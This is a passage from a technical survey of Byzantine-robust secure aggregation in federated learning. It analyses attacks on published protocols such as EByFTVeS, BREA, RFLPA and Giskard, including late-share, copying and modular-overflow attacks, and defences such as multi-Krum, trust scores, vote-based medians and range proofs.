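The participants should divide only after they have recovered the sum and converted it back to ordinary signed numbers. Division modulo p means multiplying by an inverse, which agrees with ordinary division only when the result is a whole number. The weighted average above, 3/5, would become 3 · 9 = 27, or 5 modulo 11, which the participants would read as −6 instead of 0.6.

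Li and colleagues' Algorithm 5 allows this mistake because it applies the aggregation rule, typically an average, to the shares before recovery. An implementation should sum the shares instead and divide at the end. Egger and Bitar make a similar change in a step that averages each update with its nearest neighbours, leaving out the division so that the step works with integers modulo a prime.

The divisor must be the number of accepted dealers, which may be smaller than n. If participants share whole models and the group accepts three out of four, dividing by four makes every parameter a quarter too small. If they share gradients, the same mistake only shortens the training step. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues divide by both the number of selected dealers and the scaling factor q, while So and colleagues divide only by q and use the learning rate to account for the number of dealers. This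 made little difference in the latter's experiments, where the server always selected 13 updates, but if that number varied, so would the size of the training step.

When the list of accepted dealers is public, every participant can divide the sum of the accepted updates by the number of accepted dealers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a protocol that hides from outside observers which updates it accepted and how many. Observers cannot repeat the division, so the protocol proves that the published values are the correctly rounded average of exactly the accepted updates. In a weighted version, where the weights depend on how similar the updates are, it also proves that it used the prescribed weights.

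## How a dealer is kept from adapting its update to the others

The checks described so far ensure that the participants recover the correct sum of the accepted updates. But a dealer that has seen the other updates can still choose its own to steer the average, even with valid shares and a single list of commitments. A protocol provides independence of updates if it prevents every dealer from basing its update on the others.

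### What independence requires

One way to define independence is to compare the real protocol with an ideal round in which a trusted party collects all the updates before it reveals anything. In the ideal round, Byzantine dealers can still coordinate and use what they already know, such as the current model, their own data and the averages of earlier rounds. The real protocol provides independence if Byzantine dealers can achieve only what they could also achieve in the ideal round.

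A broadcast protocol can ensure that everyone receives the same values without ensuring that the senders chose them independently. Hevia and Micciancio (2006), in *Simultaneous Broadcast Revisited*, give the example of participants who broadcast one after another, where the last sender can send a copy of a value it has just heard instead of its own.

Secrecy does not guarantee independence either. *Using non-interactive proofs to achieve independence efficiently and securely* (Gennaro, 1994) gives the example of MIT and Harvard bidding for the same piece of land. MIT sends an encrypted bid. Harvard intercepts the ciphertext and submits it as its own bid, which ties with MIT's although Harvard never learns the amount. With some encryption schemes, Harvard could also turn the ciphertext into an encryption of a different, related bid.

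Honest updates are correlated even when they are independent in this sense, because they start from the same model and often come from similar data. Hevia and Micciancio compared three published definitions of independence and proved that no protocol can meet either a 1987 definition or a later one by Gennaro when the participants' inputs are correlated in this way. The third definition, which goes back to the 1985 paper by Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues, uses the comparison with an ideal round. Protocols can meet it whatever the inputs, so it is the suitable one for model updates.

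### Simultaneity in the 1985 paper

Chor and colleagues introduced VSS to build such an ideal round out of ordinary messages. They describe a room in which each person has a blackboard. Everyone writes a message in the dark, then the light comes on and everyone reads all the boards at once. The messages are independent, nobody can change a message once the light is on, and everyone agrees on what is written on each board. Chor and colleagues call independence "simultaneity" and treat it separately from the other two properties, which any broadcast channel should have. They thought it much harder to achieve than Byzantine agreement. Two years later, Chor and Rabin also called it "a significantly harder task than mere agreement" in *Achieving independence in logarithmic number of rounds*.

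Chor and colleagues show that a participant can still adapt to the others when everyone sends an encrypted message first and opens it afterwards, if an unopened message counts as empty. Suppose three participants toss a coin by each choosing 0 or 1 and checking whether the total is odd or even. The first two open their messages, which contain 1 and 0. The third has chosen 1. If it opens its message, the total is 2, which is even. If it stays silent, its message counts as 0 and the total is 1, which is odd. The third participant can therefore pick the result, even though it could not read the other messages before choosing its own.

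VSS takes this choice away, because the others can recover a shared message without the dealer's help. If a dealer cheats during the sharing phase, everyone treats its message as empty.

*Efficient Simultaneous Broadcast*, by Faust, Käsper and Lucks, splits independence into two requirements. Participants must not be able to base their contributions on those of others or to withdraw their own later. EByFTVeS does not meet the second requirement because, as shown earlier, it accepts dealers after too few confirmations.

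### The late-share attack

The attack that Li and colleagues found on earlier designs concerns the first requirement. A malicious dealer waits for the other dealers' shares, recovers their updates and then submits an update that slows down training but still looks similar enough to the others. The attack depends on three conditions:

1. The attacker can read the other dealers' shares. This is the case in Algorithm 1, where dealers do not encrypt them.
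2. The other participants accept late submissions. According to Li and colleagues, most existing schemes do not require commitments to arrive within a set period.
3. A harmful update can pass the similarity check.

A common similarity check uses the cosine of the angle between two updates u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v)/(|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A participant accepts an update if the cosine exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it accepts any update within 60 degrees of the one it uses for comparison. Some of these updates will be harmful. An attacker that has not seen the other updates must guess which ones will pass, whereas one that has seen them can work this out before submitting anything.

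Li and colleagues support the third condition by proving that if the participants' gradients are sufficiently alike, some vector passes the check for a fixed fraction of the participants at once. They do not prove that this vector harms the model, so the evidence for harm comes from their experiments.

### Encryption and the deadline

EByFTVeS addresses the first two conditions. Encryption keeps the attacker from reading enough shares to recover an honest update, and the agreed batch excludes late submissions.

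Encryption and a deadline are both necessary. If dealers encrypted their shares but could submit them at any time, an attacker could wait for the aggregate shares, recover the sum of the other updates and then choose its own. If there were a deadline but no encryption, the attacker would only have to submit last. Faust and colleagues make the same point about networks that work in timed rounds. Messages within a round can arrive in any order, so a protocol has to withstand an adversary that always sends its messages last.

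A dealer can easily submit last in EByFTVeS because participants stop collecting requests after receiving a set number, not at a set time. With four participants, each stops after three requests, and the adversary controls when messages arrive. It can deliver the requests of participants 2, 3 and 4 to a Byzantine dealer 1 while delaying the messages those three send each other. None of them has three requests yet, so dealer 1 can examine what it has received and still submit in time. Once the network has stabilised, the adversary can delay messages only up to the limit Δ, but dealer 1 may need less time than that to examine the requests and submit its own.

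Until the batch closes, the updates therefore stay independent only if the requests reveal nothing about them. With Feldman's commitments, a dealer that submits last could use the table of likely weights described earlier to recover the other updates without decrypting any shares. This attack is inferred from the published protocol, and Pedersen's commitments would prevent it.

Neither encryption nor the deadline affects the third condition, so a dealer can still submit a harmful update that it chose without seeing the others.

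### What the consistency proof covers

Li and colleagues state in their consistency theorem that EByFTVeS is secure against the attack. However, they assume in the proof that the attack relies on sending inconsistent shares to different participants, and conclude that it is impossible because consensus delivers the same messages to everyone.

Agreement on the dealer's messages rules out a version of the attack in which the dealer prepares a different update for each victim. It does not stop the attack described in the section on timing, in which the dealer waits, chooses one harmful update and shares it consistently with everyone, because that attack requires no equivocation.

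Encryption and the order of the steps protect against late submissions, but the proof mentions encryption only as a way to prevent unauthorised changes and preserve privacy. A proof of independence would have to show that everything a Byzantine dealer sees before the batch closes could have been generated without knowing the honest updates. This is false when the scheme uses Feldman's commitments and the weights are predictable.

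### The learning experiments

Li and colleagues measured the attack's effect on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained a small convolutional neural network (CNN), a ResNet and an AlexNet on each. They ran each of the nine combinations as ordinary federated averaging without an attack, with the attack, and with both the attack and EByFTVeS. They recorded the honest participants' accuracy and the number of rounds needed to reach a target accuracy.

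The results without an attack and with the defence were almost the same, so the table combines them under "otherwise".

| Network | Images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy otherwise | Target accuracy | Rounds under attack | Rounds otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Fashion-MNIST | 84.6% | 86.9–87.0% | 80% | 22 | 12–13 |
| CNN | CIFAR-10 | 60.8% | 63.7–63.8% | 60% | 115 | 66–69 |
| ResNet | Fashion-MNIST | 89.4% | 90.5–90.6% | 89% | 48 | 22–23 |
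| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 67% | 43 | 24–27 |
| AlexNet | Fashion-MNIST | 86.5% | about 88% | 85% | 48 | 25–28 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 68.5–68.8% | 65% | 102 | about 79 |

The attack lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points on these two datasets. On MNIST, the three settings differed by at most 0.3 points and six rounds. This accuracy difference is hardly a measurable effect, since the results without an attack and with the defence differ by as much elsewhere.

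The delay looks more serious, with training taking roughly 1.3 to 2.2 times as many rounds to reach the target accuracy. But in several cases the target was only just below the best accuracy the attacked model reached. The ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, for example, had to reach 89 per cent and levelled off at 89.4 under attack. A model improves slowly near its best accuracy, so a small loss of accuracy can add many rounds. This does not explain the whole delay, because the CNN on Fashion-MNIST also needed nearly twice as many rounds although its target was well below its final accuracy.

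The experiments do not show how much the attacker gained by seeing the other updates, because they include no comparison with an attacker that submits a harmful update without having seen them. They also do not separate the effect of encryption from that of the deadline. If EByFTVeS simply excluded the late update, the honest participants were left with ordinary federated averaging, which would explain why their accuracy recovered. Li and colleagues did not test other attacks or compare EByFTVeS with other defences against poisoning. They also do not report the number of participants in these runs, so it is unclear how the results would change in a larger group, where one dealer has less influence on the average.

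### Copied submissions

A dealer can copy another dealer's submission despite a deadline, because copying takes almost no time. Encrypting the shares does not prevent this either, because the dealer can copy them without reading them.

In the first example, the updates were 0.12, −0.05, 0.09 and 0.04. Suppose dealer 4 is Byzantine and receives dealer 1's request, which contains the encrypted shares and the commitments. It sends the same ciphertexts and commitments to everyone under its own name. Each participant decrypts the same share from dealer 4 as from dealer 1. The share matches the copied commitments, so Feldman's check succeeds and everyone confirms dealer 4. The recovered sum is 12 − 5 + 9 + 12 = 28, and the average is 0.07 instead of 0.05. A similarity check does not help, since the copy passes whenever the original does.

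This attack is inferred from the text of the protocol. Li and colleagues do not describe anything inside the ciphertext that identifies the dealer.

A participant might copy another's update to avoid the work of training. Copying can also weaken privacy. In a group of 40 with 13 Byzantine participants, all 13 could copy the same hospital's update, which would then make up 14/40 of the average, or 35 per cent. If delayed messages reduced the batch to 15 dealers, the worst case calculated earlier, the proportion would be 14/15, and the average would be almost identical to that hospital's update.

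Gennaro found the same weakness in an electronic voting scheme that Sako and Kilian had presented in 1994. In this scheme, a voter splits the vote, +1 or −1, into two numbers that add up to it and encrypts one for each of two counting centres. The voter also publishes values that let the centres check these numbers, and a proof that the vote is valid. Another voter could copy the whole message, including the proof, and so cast the same vote without knowing what it was.

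Copying is harder when dealers send their shares over private connections, because a dealer cannot pass on shares it has never received. Faust and colleagues note that Pedersen's VSS could provide simultaneous broadcast in such a network. EByFTVeS sends the encrypted shares to everyone so that a dealer cannot equivocate, but this also gives a dealer everything it needs to copy another dealer's shares.

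One simple remedy is to count identical submissions once. Honest dealers draw random coefficients, so two of them almost never publish the same commitments. The participants do not need to find out who copied, since both submissions contain the same update. They only have to keep one whose shares are valid.

This rule works only against exact copies. Gennaro rejected a similar rule for voting, partly because it assumes that nobody can disguise a copy. Some encryption schemes let anyone turn an encryption of x into an encryption of −x. With such a scheme, dealer 4 could reverse the sign of each of dealer 1's encrypted shares and replace each commitment C with 1/C. The check would still succeed, and dealer 4's update would cancel dealer 1's.

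A commitment scheme is non-malleable if nobody can use one commitment to produce another to a related value. Faust and colleagues warn that the usual definition does not exclude exact copies, so a protocol that uses such commitments still needs a separate defence against copying.

### Tying a submission to its dealer

Signing the requests does not solve the problem, because the copier can replace the original signature with its own. The dealer's identity has to be part of something the copier cannot recreate.

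One option is to encrypt the dealer's identity and the round number together with each share. Recipients reject a share if the identity inside does not match the sender, and the round number stops dealers from reusing old submissions. A dealer copying another's update would have to re-encrypt every share with its own identity, but it can read only its own share and those of its colluders. At most f Byzantine participants would confirm the copy, which is too few even under the rule in Algorithm 5 if t = f. The encryption scheme must be non-malleable, or the copying dealer could change the identity inside the ciphertext.

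Another way is to give each participant its own key for encrypting the values it announces. In the protocol by Faust and colleagues, every participant first shares a secret decryption key with VSS. In each later round it broadcasts an encrypted value and then opens it. If it refuses to open the value, the others recover the key and open it themselves. Copying another participant's ciphertext is useless because it is decrypted with the copier's key, which gives a different value. The protocol needs VSS only once for many rounds, so repeating it is much more efficient. But it reveals every participant's value at the end, so federated learning could not use it for updates that must stay private.

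A third option keeps the updates hidden. Each dealer proves that it knows the number behind its commitment without revealing it. For a Feldman commitment C₀ = g^s, a standard proof works as follows:

1. The dealer draws a random number k and publishes K = g^k.
2. It computes a challenge e by hashing K, C₀, its identity and the round number.
3. It publishes the answer z = k + es (mod p).
4. Everyone recomputes e and tests whether g^z = K · C₀^e.

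In the earlier example with g = 64 and λ = 607, dealer 1 has s = 12 and C₀ = 247. Suppose it draws k = 5, so K = 100, and the hash gives the challenge e = 3. The answer is z = 5 + 3 · 12 = 41. Both sides of the test equal 489, so the proof succeeds. If dealer 4 copies the proof, the hash includes dealer 4's identity and gives a different challenge, say e = 7. The left side is still 489, but the right side is now 376, so the proof fails. Dealer 4 cannot compute the correct answer to the new challenge without knowing s.

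The hash must cover the identity of the participant making the proof. Sako and Kilian's voting scheme already had a proof of this general type, but its hash left out the voter's identity, so another voter could copy the proof along with the vote. Gennaro proposed adding the identity to the hash, and Sako and Kilian independently found a similar solution. The security of such proofs depends on the hash function behaving like a random one. Gennaro also describes a version without this assumption, in which each participant uses a different public random string for its proof.

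In the earlier alternative, participants proved their knowledge interactively, by answering one another's questions. If two such proofs run at the same time, a cheater can pass the questions it receives to an honest participant and return that participant's answers as its own. Running the proofs one after another prevents this but takes about 2n rounds of messages for n participants. Chor and Rabin reduced this to the order of log n rounds by arranging the proofs so that every pair of participants has a phase in which one proves while the other only checks. Gennaro's non-interactive proofs need only a constant number of rounds.

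A dealer with d parameters does not need d separate proofs. It can combine its commitments by raising them to successive powers of the challenge, and answer with

z = k + es₁ + e²s₂ + … + e^d s_d (mod p).

With Pedersen's commitments, the dealer gives a second answer for the blinding numbers. Pedersen's commitments are the better choice here too, because if a copier can recover an update from Feldman's commitments with a table of guesses, it can share that update again with a new polynomial. The new ciphertexts would contain the copier's own identity, and its proof of knowledge would be genuine.

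## How harmful updates are excluded without being seen

A poisoned update can pass every check on its shares, as shown earlier, and plain averaging does not limit the damage. One participant can shift the average by any amount by changing its own update by n times that amount. In the first example, dealer 4 could move the average from 0.05 to −1 by sharing −4.16 instead of 0.04, if the prime is large enough to represent that number.

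Protocols defend against poisoned updates in two ways, both of which must keep the updates hidden. Some compare the updates with each other or with a reference, and drop or downweight outliers. Others make each dealer prove that its update is within agreed limits.

### Measuring distances on shares

To find outliers in BREA, the single-server protocol from 2020, So and colleagues use the fact that participants can multiply shares as well as add them. Participant i holds a share from every dealer. For each pair of dealers j and k, it subtracts one share from the other, squares the entries and adds them up:

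H(i) = |Fⱼ(i) − Fₖ(i)|²,

where Fⱼ stands for dealer j's d polynomials. It sends this single number to the server. The numbers for one pair all lie on the polynomial H(z) = |Fⱼ(z) − Fₖ(z)|², and H(0) is the squared distance between the two updates. Squaring doubles the degree from t to 2t, so the server needs 2t + 1 correct values. It corrects false ones with Reed–Solomon decoding, as described earlier.

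In the round worked by hand modulo 11, dealer 1 has the polynomial 2 + 3z and dealer 2 has 1 + 5z. Participant 1 holds the shares 5 and 6, participant 2 holds 8 and 0, and participant 3 holds 0 and 5. The squared differences between each participant's two shares are 1, 9 and 3 modulo 11. Interpolation at zero gives 3 · 1 − 3 · 9 + 1 · 3 = −21, which is 1 modulo 11, the squared distance between the updates 2 and 1.

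The dealers' commitments cannot replace decoding here. Multiplying Feldman commitments checks a sum, but not a square.

### Choosing updates with multi-Krum

The server feeds the distances into multi-Krum, a variant of a 2017 rule called Krum. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it, then returns the update with the lowest score. At most f − 1 of a Byzantine update's neighbours can also be Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 1 are honest. A Byzantine update therefore cannot get a low score merely by being close to other Byzantine updates.

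In this example, seven participants, two of them Byzantine, train a model with one parameter. The honest updates, in hundredths, are 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and both Byzantine participants send 90. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three closest neighbours, then returns the update with the lowest score. It returns 6, which scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, while each 90 scores 0 + 81² + 82² = 13,285. The average of all seven updates would be 30.3, compared with 6.4 for the honest updates alone.

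Krum keeps only one update, while Multi-Krum keeps m (here m no longer means the number of training examples). In BREA, the server selects the update with the lowest score, removes it from the list, recalculates the scores with one fewer neighbour, and repeats this until it has m updates. It then announces the selected dealers. The participants add their shares from those dealers only, and the server recovers the sum.

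### How large the group must be

Each step puts a condition on the number of participants:

- Checking the dealers' shares requires an honest majority among those still present, so n ≥ 2f + D + 1.
- Decoding the distances requires n ≥ D + 2f + 2t + 1, because their polynomial has degree 2t.
- Decoding the sum of the selected updates requires n ≥ D + 2f + t + 1.
- Multi-Krum requires n − m > 2f + 2, or n ≥ 2f + m + 3. Krum itself needs more than 2f + 2 updates, and this must still hold after the server has removed m honest ones from the list.

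The condition for the distances covers those for the shares and the sum, so together they give

n ≥ 2f + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2t).

BREA's main experiment had n = 40, f = 12, t = 7 and m = 13. The right-hand side is then 25 + max(15, D + 14), which is 40 as long as D is at most 1. ByzSecAgg (Jahani-Nezhad et al.) uses the same rule but requires n ≥ 2f + D + m + 3, because a participant that drops out before sharing leaves one fewer update to compare. Under that condition, BREA's experiment could not tolerate any dropouts.

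With t = f, decoding the distances takes at least 4f + 1 participants, whereas BFT consensus needs only 3f + 1. In a group of n = 3f + 1, participants using Multi-Krum can select at most m = f − 2 updates. A group of 40 with f = 13 can therefore select at most 11, although at least 27 are honest. A group of four, the smallest that can withstand one Byzantine participant, cannot use Multi-Krum.

### How far BREA's evidence reaches

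So and colleagues trained an image classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits, with 1,500 images per participant. With 12 Byzantine participants out of 40, BREA reached an accuracy comparable to that of federated averaging without attackers, and at a similar speed. Federated averaging with 12 attackers diverged. A test on CIFAR-10, using a model with about a million parameters, gave a similar result.

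The attackers in these tests were easy to detect because they sent vectors drawn at random from the integers modulo p. With p = 2³² − 5 and q = 1,024, each entry represents a number between about −2.1 million and 2.1 million. An attacker trying to avoid detection would send vectors much closer to the honest updates.

The theory assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution, so every honest update is an unbiased estimate of the same gradient. As So and colleagues point out, without this assumption an update may be far from the others because of unusual data instead of an attack. They ran one test with unequal data, giving each of 100 participants images of only two digits. BREA again matched federated averaging with 20 Byzantine participants, but these too sent random vectors.

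The convergence theorem concludes that the gradient shrinks to zero, which contradicts its requirement that the true gradient be longer than η√d·σ′ at every point. Here d is the number of parameters, σ′ measures the noise in one entry of an honest update, and η depends on n and f. For n = 40 and f = 12, η is about 25.6. The noise includes the random rounding, for which So and colleagues use the upper limit 1/(2q), so σ′ is never smaller than 1/(2q). With a million parameters and q = 1,024, the gradient must therefore stay longer than about 12.5. A corrected theorem could guarantee only that training continues until the gradient is about as small as that limit, which a larger q would lower.

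### What the server learns from the selection

BREA's server sees the squared distance between every pair of updates, or 780 distances for 40 participants. These distances reveal which hospitals have similar updates, and therefore perhaps similar patients, and which hospital's update is unlike the others. Participants also learn from the announced list whose updates the server left out.

Distances become more revealing if the server works with participants. Suppose two colluders share the updates 0 and v, where v is any vector they like. For every honest update w, the server then learns |w|² and |w − v|² and can calculate

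w · v = (|w|² + |v|² − |w − v|²)/2.

If v is the gradient for a particular patient's record, an unusually large value suggests that the hospital trained on that record. This attack, which is inferred from the protocol, works even if the server rejects the colluders' updates, because the server still receives the distances. The threat model of So and colleagues excludes collusion with the server. A group without a server could not rely on that exclusion, because its participants would have to publish the distances to agree on the selection, and any two colluders could then make the measurement.

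BREA leaks more than the distances, because decoding gives the server the whole polynomial H, including coefficients that mix the updates with the dealers' random numbers. For a model with one parameter and t = 1, H is a perfect square. In the example above it is 1 − 4z + 4z² = (1 − 2z)², so the server also learns the difference between the dealers' random coefficients, up to its sign. With many parameters, H is a sum of d squares, so the server cannot simply take a root. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises*, Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2024) note that H is not completely random and may therefore give the server extra knowledge, but they do not describe an attack that uses it.

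### Distances between updates in pieces

ByzSecAgg prevents this additional leak, but must first overcome a problem caused by how it shortens shares. Each dealer cuts its update into K sub-vectors and encodes them all in one polynomial. If participants squared the differences between these shares, the result would mix products of different sub-vectors, and the distance would not appear as a separate coefficient.

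Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues solve this with a second polynomial that contains the same sub-vectors in reverse order. Participants multiply the difference between two dealers' first shares by the difference between their second shares. For K = 2, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between the two dealers' first and second sub-vectors. The product begins

(Δ₁ + Δ₂z + …) · (Δ₂ + Δ₁z + …) = Δ₁ · Δ₂ + (|Δ₁|² + |Δ₂|²)z + …

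The coefficient of z is the squared distance between the complete updates. If the two updates differ by 3 in one entry and 4 in the other, the product starts with 12 + 25z, and 25 is the squared distance. For general K, the squared distance is the coefficient of z^(K−1). The existing commitments cover the second polynomial, so a dealer cannot build it from a different update.

The other coefficients, such as the 12 in this example, would reveal how the sub-vectors relate to each other, so each dealer also shares random noise polynomials in which the coefficient of z^(K−1) is zero. Participants add the noise from both dealers to the product before sending it to the server. The noise changes every coefficient except the distance, so the server learns the distance and nothing else from the polynomial.

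All pairwise distances remain visible, because multi-Krum needs them. The published protocol also leaves out the noise when K = 1, so in that case it has the same additional leak as BREA. An implementation should keep the noise for every K.

The product has degree 2(K + t − 1), and the server needs 2(K + t + f) − 1 results to decode it. With n = 1,000, f = t = 100, D = 200 and K = 200, it needs 799 results from the 800 participants that remain.

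### Comparing updates with a trusted reference

Multi-Krum needs a majority of honest updates that resemble each other. A server with some reliable data of its own can use that as the standard instead. Mai, Yan and Pang (2024), in *RFLPA*, adopt a rule called FLTrust, in which the server computes a reference update g₀ from a small, clean dataset of perhaps 200 examples. Each participant scales its update gᵢ to the length of g₀. The server then gives it the trust score

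TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)),

and the new update is the average of the scaled updates, weighted by their trust scores. An update at right angles to the reference, or pointing away from it, gets a score of 0 and has no influence. Scaling removes the advantage of sending a very large update.

RFLPA, by Mai and colleagues, packs several entries of an update into each polynomial, much as ByzSecAgg does. If participants multiplied their shares of gᵢ and g₀ and sent the results straight to the server, it would obtain a separate product for each packed position. Since the server has g₀, it could use these products to work out parts of the update. The participants therefore share their results among themselves once more and add up the positions before the server receives anything. RFLPA uses this step for both the cosine and the length, which the server checks.

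The server still learns every participant's trust score. RFLPA rounds towards zero, because an update that rounding made longer than the reference would fail the length check. This makes its rounding biased, unlike BREA's.

Mai and colleagues compared RFLPA with BREA and federated averaging under two attacks. In one, 30 per cent of participants sent random gradients with a standard deviation of 200. In the other, the same proportion trained on false labels.

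| Images | Attack | Federated averaging | BREA | RFLPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random gradients | 45% | 81% | 82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | False labels | 69% | 81% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random gradients | 13% | 68% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | False labels | 59% | 65% | 69% |

Both defences work against these attacks, and the differences between them are mostly small. But each loses two to six points when nobody attacks. As in BREA's own tests, the random gradients were extreme outliers.

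The rule depends on the server's clean dataset. If its 200 examples come from adults, a children's hospital may get a low trust score in every round. The server operator can also decide which updates count by choosing the examples. A group without a server would first have to agree on who would choose them.

### Hiding the scores as well

Xia and colleagues use the same rule in ByITFL, but the server learns neither distances nor trust scores. Their privacy guarantee holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Participants can compute only sums and products on shares, which is not enough to replace a negative cosine with zero, so ByITFL approximates the function max(0, x) with a polynomial of degree k. The participants compute shares of the sum of all trust scores and of the weighted sum of all updates, then multiply both by the same random number, which nobody knows. The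 server recovers the two products and divides the second by the first, which cancels the random number and leaves the weighted average.

As in BREA, each multiplication produces a polynomial that is no longer completely random. Participants fix this by sharing their results again and combining the new shares into a fresh random polynomial.

The higher degrees require a large group. With K sub-vectors, ByITFL needs

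n ≥ 2f + (k + 2)(K + t − 1) + D + 1.

For k = 6, K = 1 and t = f, this becomes n ≥ 10f + D + 1, so a group of 40 can withstand at most three Byzantine participants. Xia and colleagues tested how well the polynomial replaces max(0, x) using 40 participants, 20 of them Byzantine, which is far outside this bound. The polynomial performed about as well as the original rule on MNIST, but this does not show that the complete protocol could withstand 20 attackers. Unlike max(0, x), the polynomial is not exactly zero for all negative cosines, so an update that points away from the reference may keep a little influence.

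### Mixing neighbours when data differ

Egger and Bitar address the case in which honest participants have different data and the server has no clean dataset. They use nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the sum of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. Krum or multi-Krum then selects from these mixtures. Mixing averages out some of the differences between honest updates, which makes real outliers easier to recognise.

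The server needs the mixtures, but the participants should not learn who is close to whom, and the server should not learn the sum of any small group of updates. The protocol works as follows:

1. Participants share their updates and compute shares of all pairwise distances, adding common random noise that the server does not know. The server recovers the distances and determines each participant's neighbours.
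2. For each mixture, participants add the same secret random vector to all their shares of the updates.
3. The server requests the sum of the chosen updates by private information retrieval, a method for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which one. Here each participant acts as a database that holds a share of every update. The server receives the mixture, still hidden by the random vector.
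4. The server splits this hidden mixture into new shares. The participants subtract the random vector, so they now hold shares of the true mixture.
5. The participants compute distances between the mixtures, and the server applies Krum or multi-Krum and recovers the result.

The protocol needs n > 3f and n > 2(t + f), so with t = f it requires at least 4f + 1 participants, like BREA without dropouts. The server still sees the distances between updates, and now also sees the distances between mixtures. It must not collude with any participant, because any one of them could give it the secret random vectors. The server could then read the mixtures and subtract two that differ in one neighbour, which would reveal the difference between two participants' updates.

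Egger and Bitar tested the rule on MNIST, with the digits distributed very unevenly among 40 participants, 10 of them Byzantine. The attackers chose from four methods. In "a little is enough", they shift their updates slightly, staying within the normal spread of honest ones. In "fall of empires", they send updates that point against the honest average. In sign flipping, they reverse their own updates, and in label flipping, they train on false labels. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs.

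| Rule | A little is enough | Fall of empires | Sign flipping | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 74.0% | 23.5% | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| Krum after mixing | 86.9% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 89.7% |
| Multi-Krum, as in BREA and ByzSecAgg | 86.1% | 45.5% | 52.8% | 87.1% |
| Multi-Krum after mixing | 86.9% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 89.3% |

BREA's rule, multi-Krum, had matched undisturbed training in So and colleagues' test with unequal data. Under two of these attacks, however, the model classified only about half the digits correctly, probably because the attackers sent plausible updates instead of random numbers. Mixing raised the accuracy by 8 to 15 points there, but the model still misclassified about four digits in ten. Multi-Krum's gains from mixing against the other two attacks were within the variation between runs.

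### Counting votes instead of measuring distances

Distances become a burden in large groups, because the number of pairs grows with the square of n. Giskard, which Touat and colleagues published in June 2026 for groups without a server, uses the median of each parameter instead. The participants find the median by a series of votes:

1. The protocol announces a test value for each parameter, starting in the middle of the permitted range.
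2. Each participant compares its own entry with the test value and shares a single bit, which is 1 if the entry is no larger and 0 otherwise.
3. Small, randomly chosen committees check that each shared number b really is 0 or 1, by computing b(1 − b) on the shares and testing whether it is zero. They count an invalid vote as 0.
4. The committees form a tree. Each adds up the votes it has received and passes shares of the total to the next level.
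5. The committee at the top adds random noise for differential privacy and reveals the count. If more than half the votes are 1, the median lies below the test value, otherwise above it. The next vote halves the remaining range.

A range from −1 to 1 with a precision of 1/1,024 takes 11 votes. A Byzantine participant can change each count by at most one. In the example with seven participants, the median of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 90 and 90 is 8, and it would still be 8 if the attackers sent 90 million instead of 90. Giskard as a whole tolerates f < n/4 Byzantine participants, because the committees that count the votes must be mostly honest.

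Touat and colleagues prove that without noise, and apart from the limited precision, the median of a parameter differs from the honest average by at most √κ times the standard deviation of the honest entries, where

κ = (n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f)

and ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. For n = 40 and f = 9, √κ is about 1.7. The bound grows with the spread of the honest updates, so attackers have more room when participants' data differ.

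The privacy noise acts like additional false votes. The formula in Touat and colleagues' privacy theorem implies that, in a single training round for a million parameters, with 11 votes each and a privacy budget of about ε = 8.4 (at δ = 10⁻⁶), the noise can shift a count by about 15,000 votes, with a one per cent chance of a larger error. That is a small proportion of a million phones, a group size they tested, but it would far outnumber the votes of 40 hospitals.

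Taking the median also suppresses legitimate updates that come from only a minority of participants. If fewer than half the participants in the language model mentioned earlier use a word, and no attacker interferes, the median update to that word's parameters stays at or very near zero, so the model barely learns the word.

### Large entries that look small

Giskard's check on votes is exact, but protocols that measure distances or lengths modulo p can fail because p is chosen to be large enough for honest updates, and a Byzantine dealer can share values outside that range.

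Suppose p = 101 and all honest participants have zeros in the same two entries of their updates. A dealer takes a normal update and puts 10 in one of these entries and 1 in the other. This should increase its squared distance from every honest update by 10² + 1² = 101. But 101 is 0 modulo 101, so the squared distance the server computes does not change.

The trick works for every prime, because every positive integer is the sum of four squares. A dealer that writes p as a² + b² + c² + e² can add these four numbers to four such entries. With BREA's 32-bit prime and q = 1,024, at least one of them represents a value of 32 or more, which is very large for a model parameter. With the 256-bit primes that secure commitments require, the value could be far larger. If multi-Krum selects the update, all four values enter the sum.

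RFLPA and ByITFL are easier to attack because participants know the reference update, g₀. A dealer can take g₀ and add the four numbers to entries where it is zero. The length and the cosine do not change modulo p, so the update passes the length check and gets the highest trust score. These attacks are inferred from the published equations. BREA's conversion rule also helps attackers because it treats decoded distances above (p − 1)/2 as negative numbers, which lower an attacker's score.

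To close the gap, dealers have to prove that every entry lies in the agreed range.

### Proving that an update stays within limits

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a committed number lies in a range without revealing the number. One simple method uses Pedersen commitments. To prove that w lies between 0 and 2^k − 1, the dealer commits separately to each of the k bits of w and proves that each commitment contains 0 or 1. Anyone can then raise the commitment to bit b (counting from 0) to the power 2^b, multiply the results and check that the product matches the commitment to w. Shifting the range allows for negative entries. An entry between −1 and 1 with q = 1,024 has 2,049 possible values, so it needs 12 bits, and a second proof of the same kind excludes the unused values.

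Once the dealer has proved that every entry is in range, it can also prove a limit on the update's Euclidean length. It commits to the square of each entry, proves that the squares are correct and shows that their sum is at most B², where B is the maximum permitted length. The prime must be larger than the largest possible sum, so that the sum doesn't wrap around.

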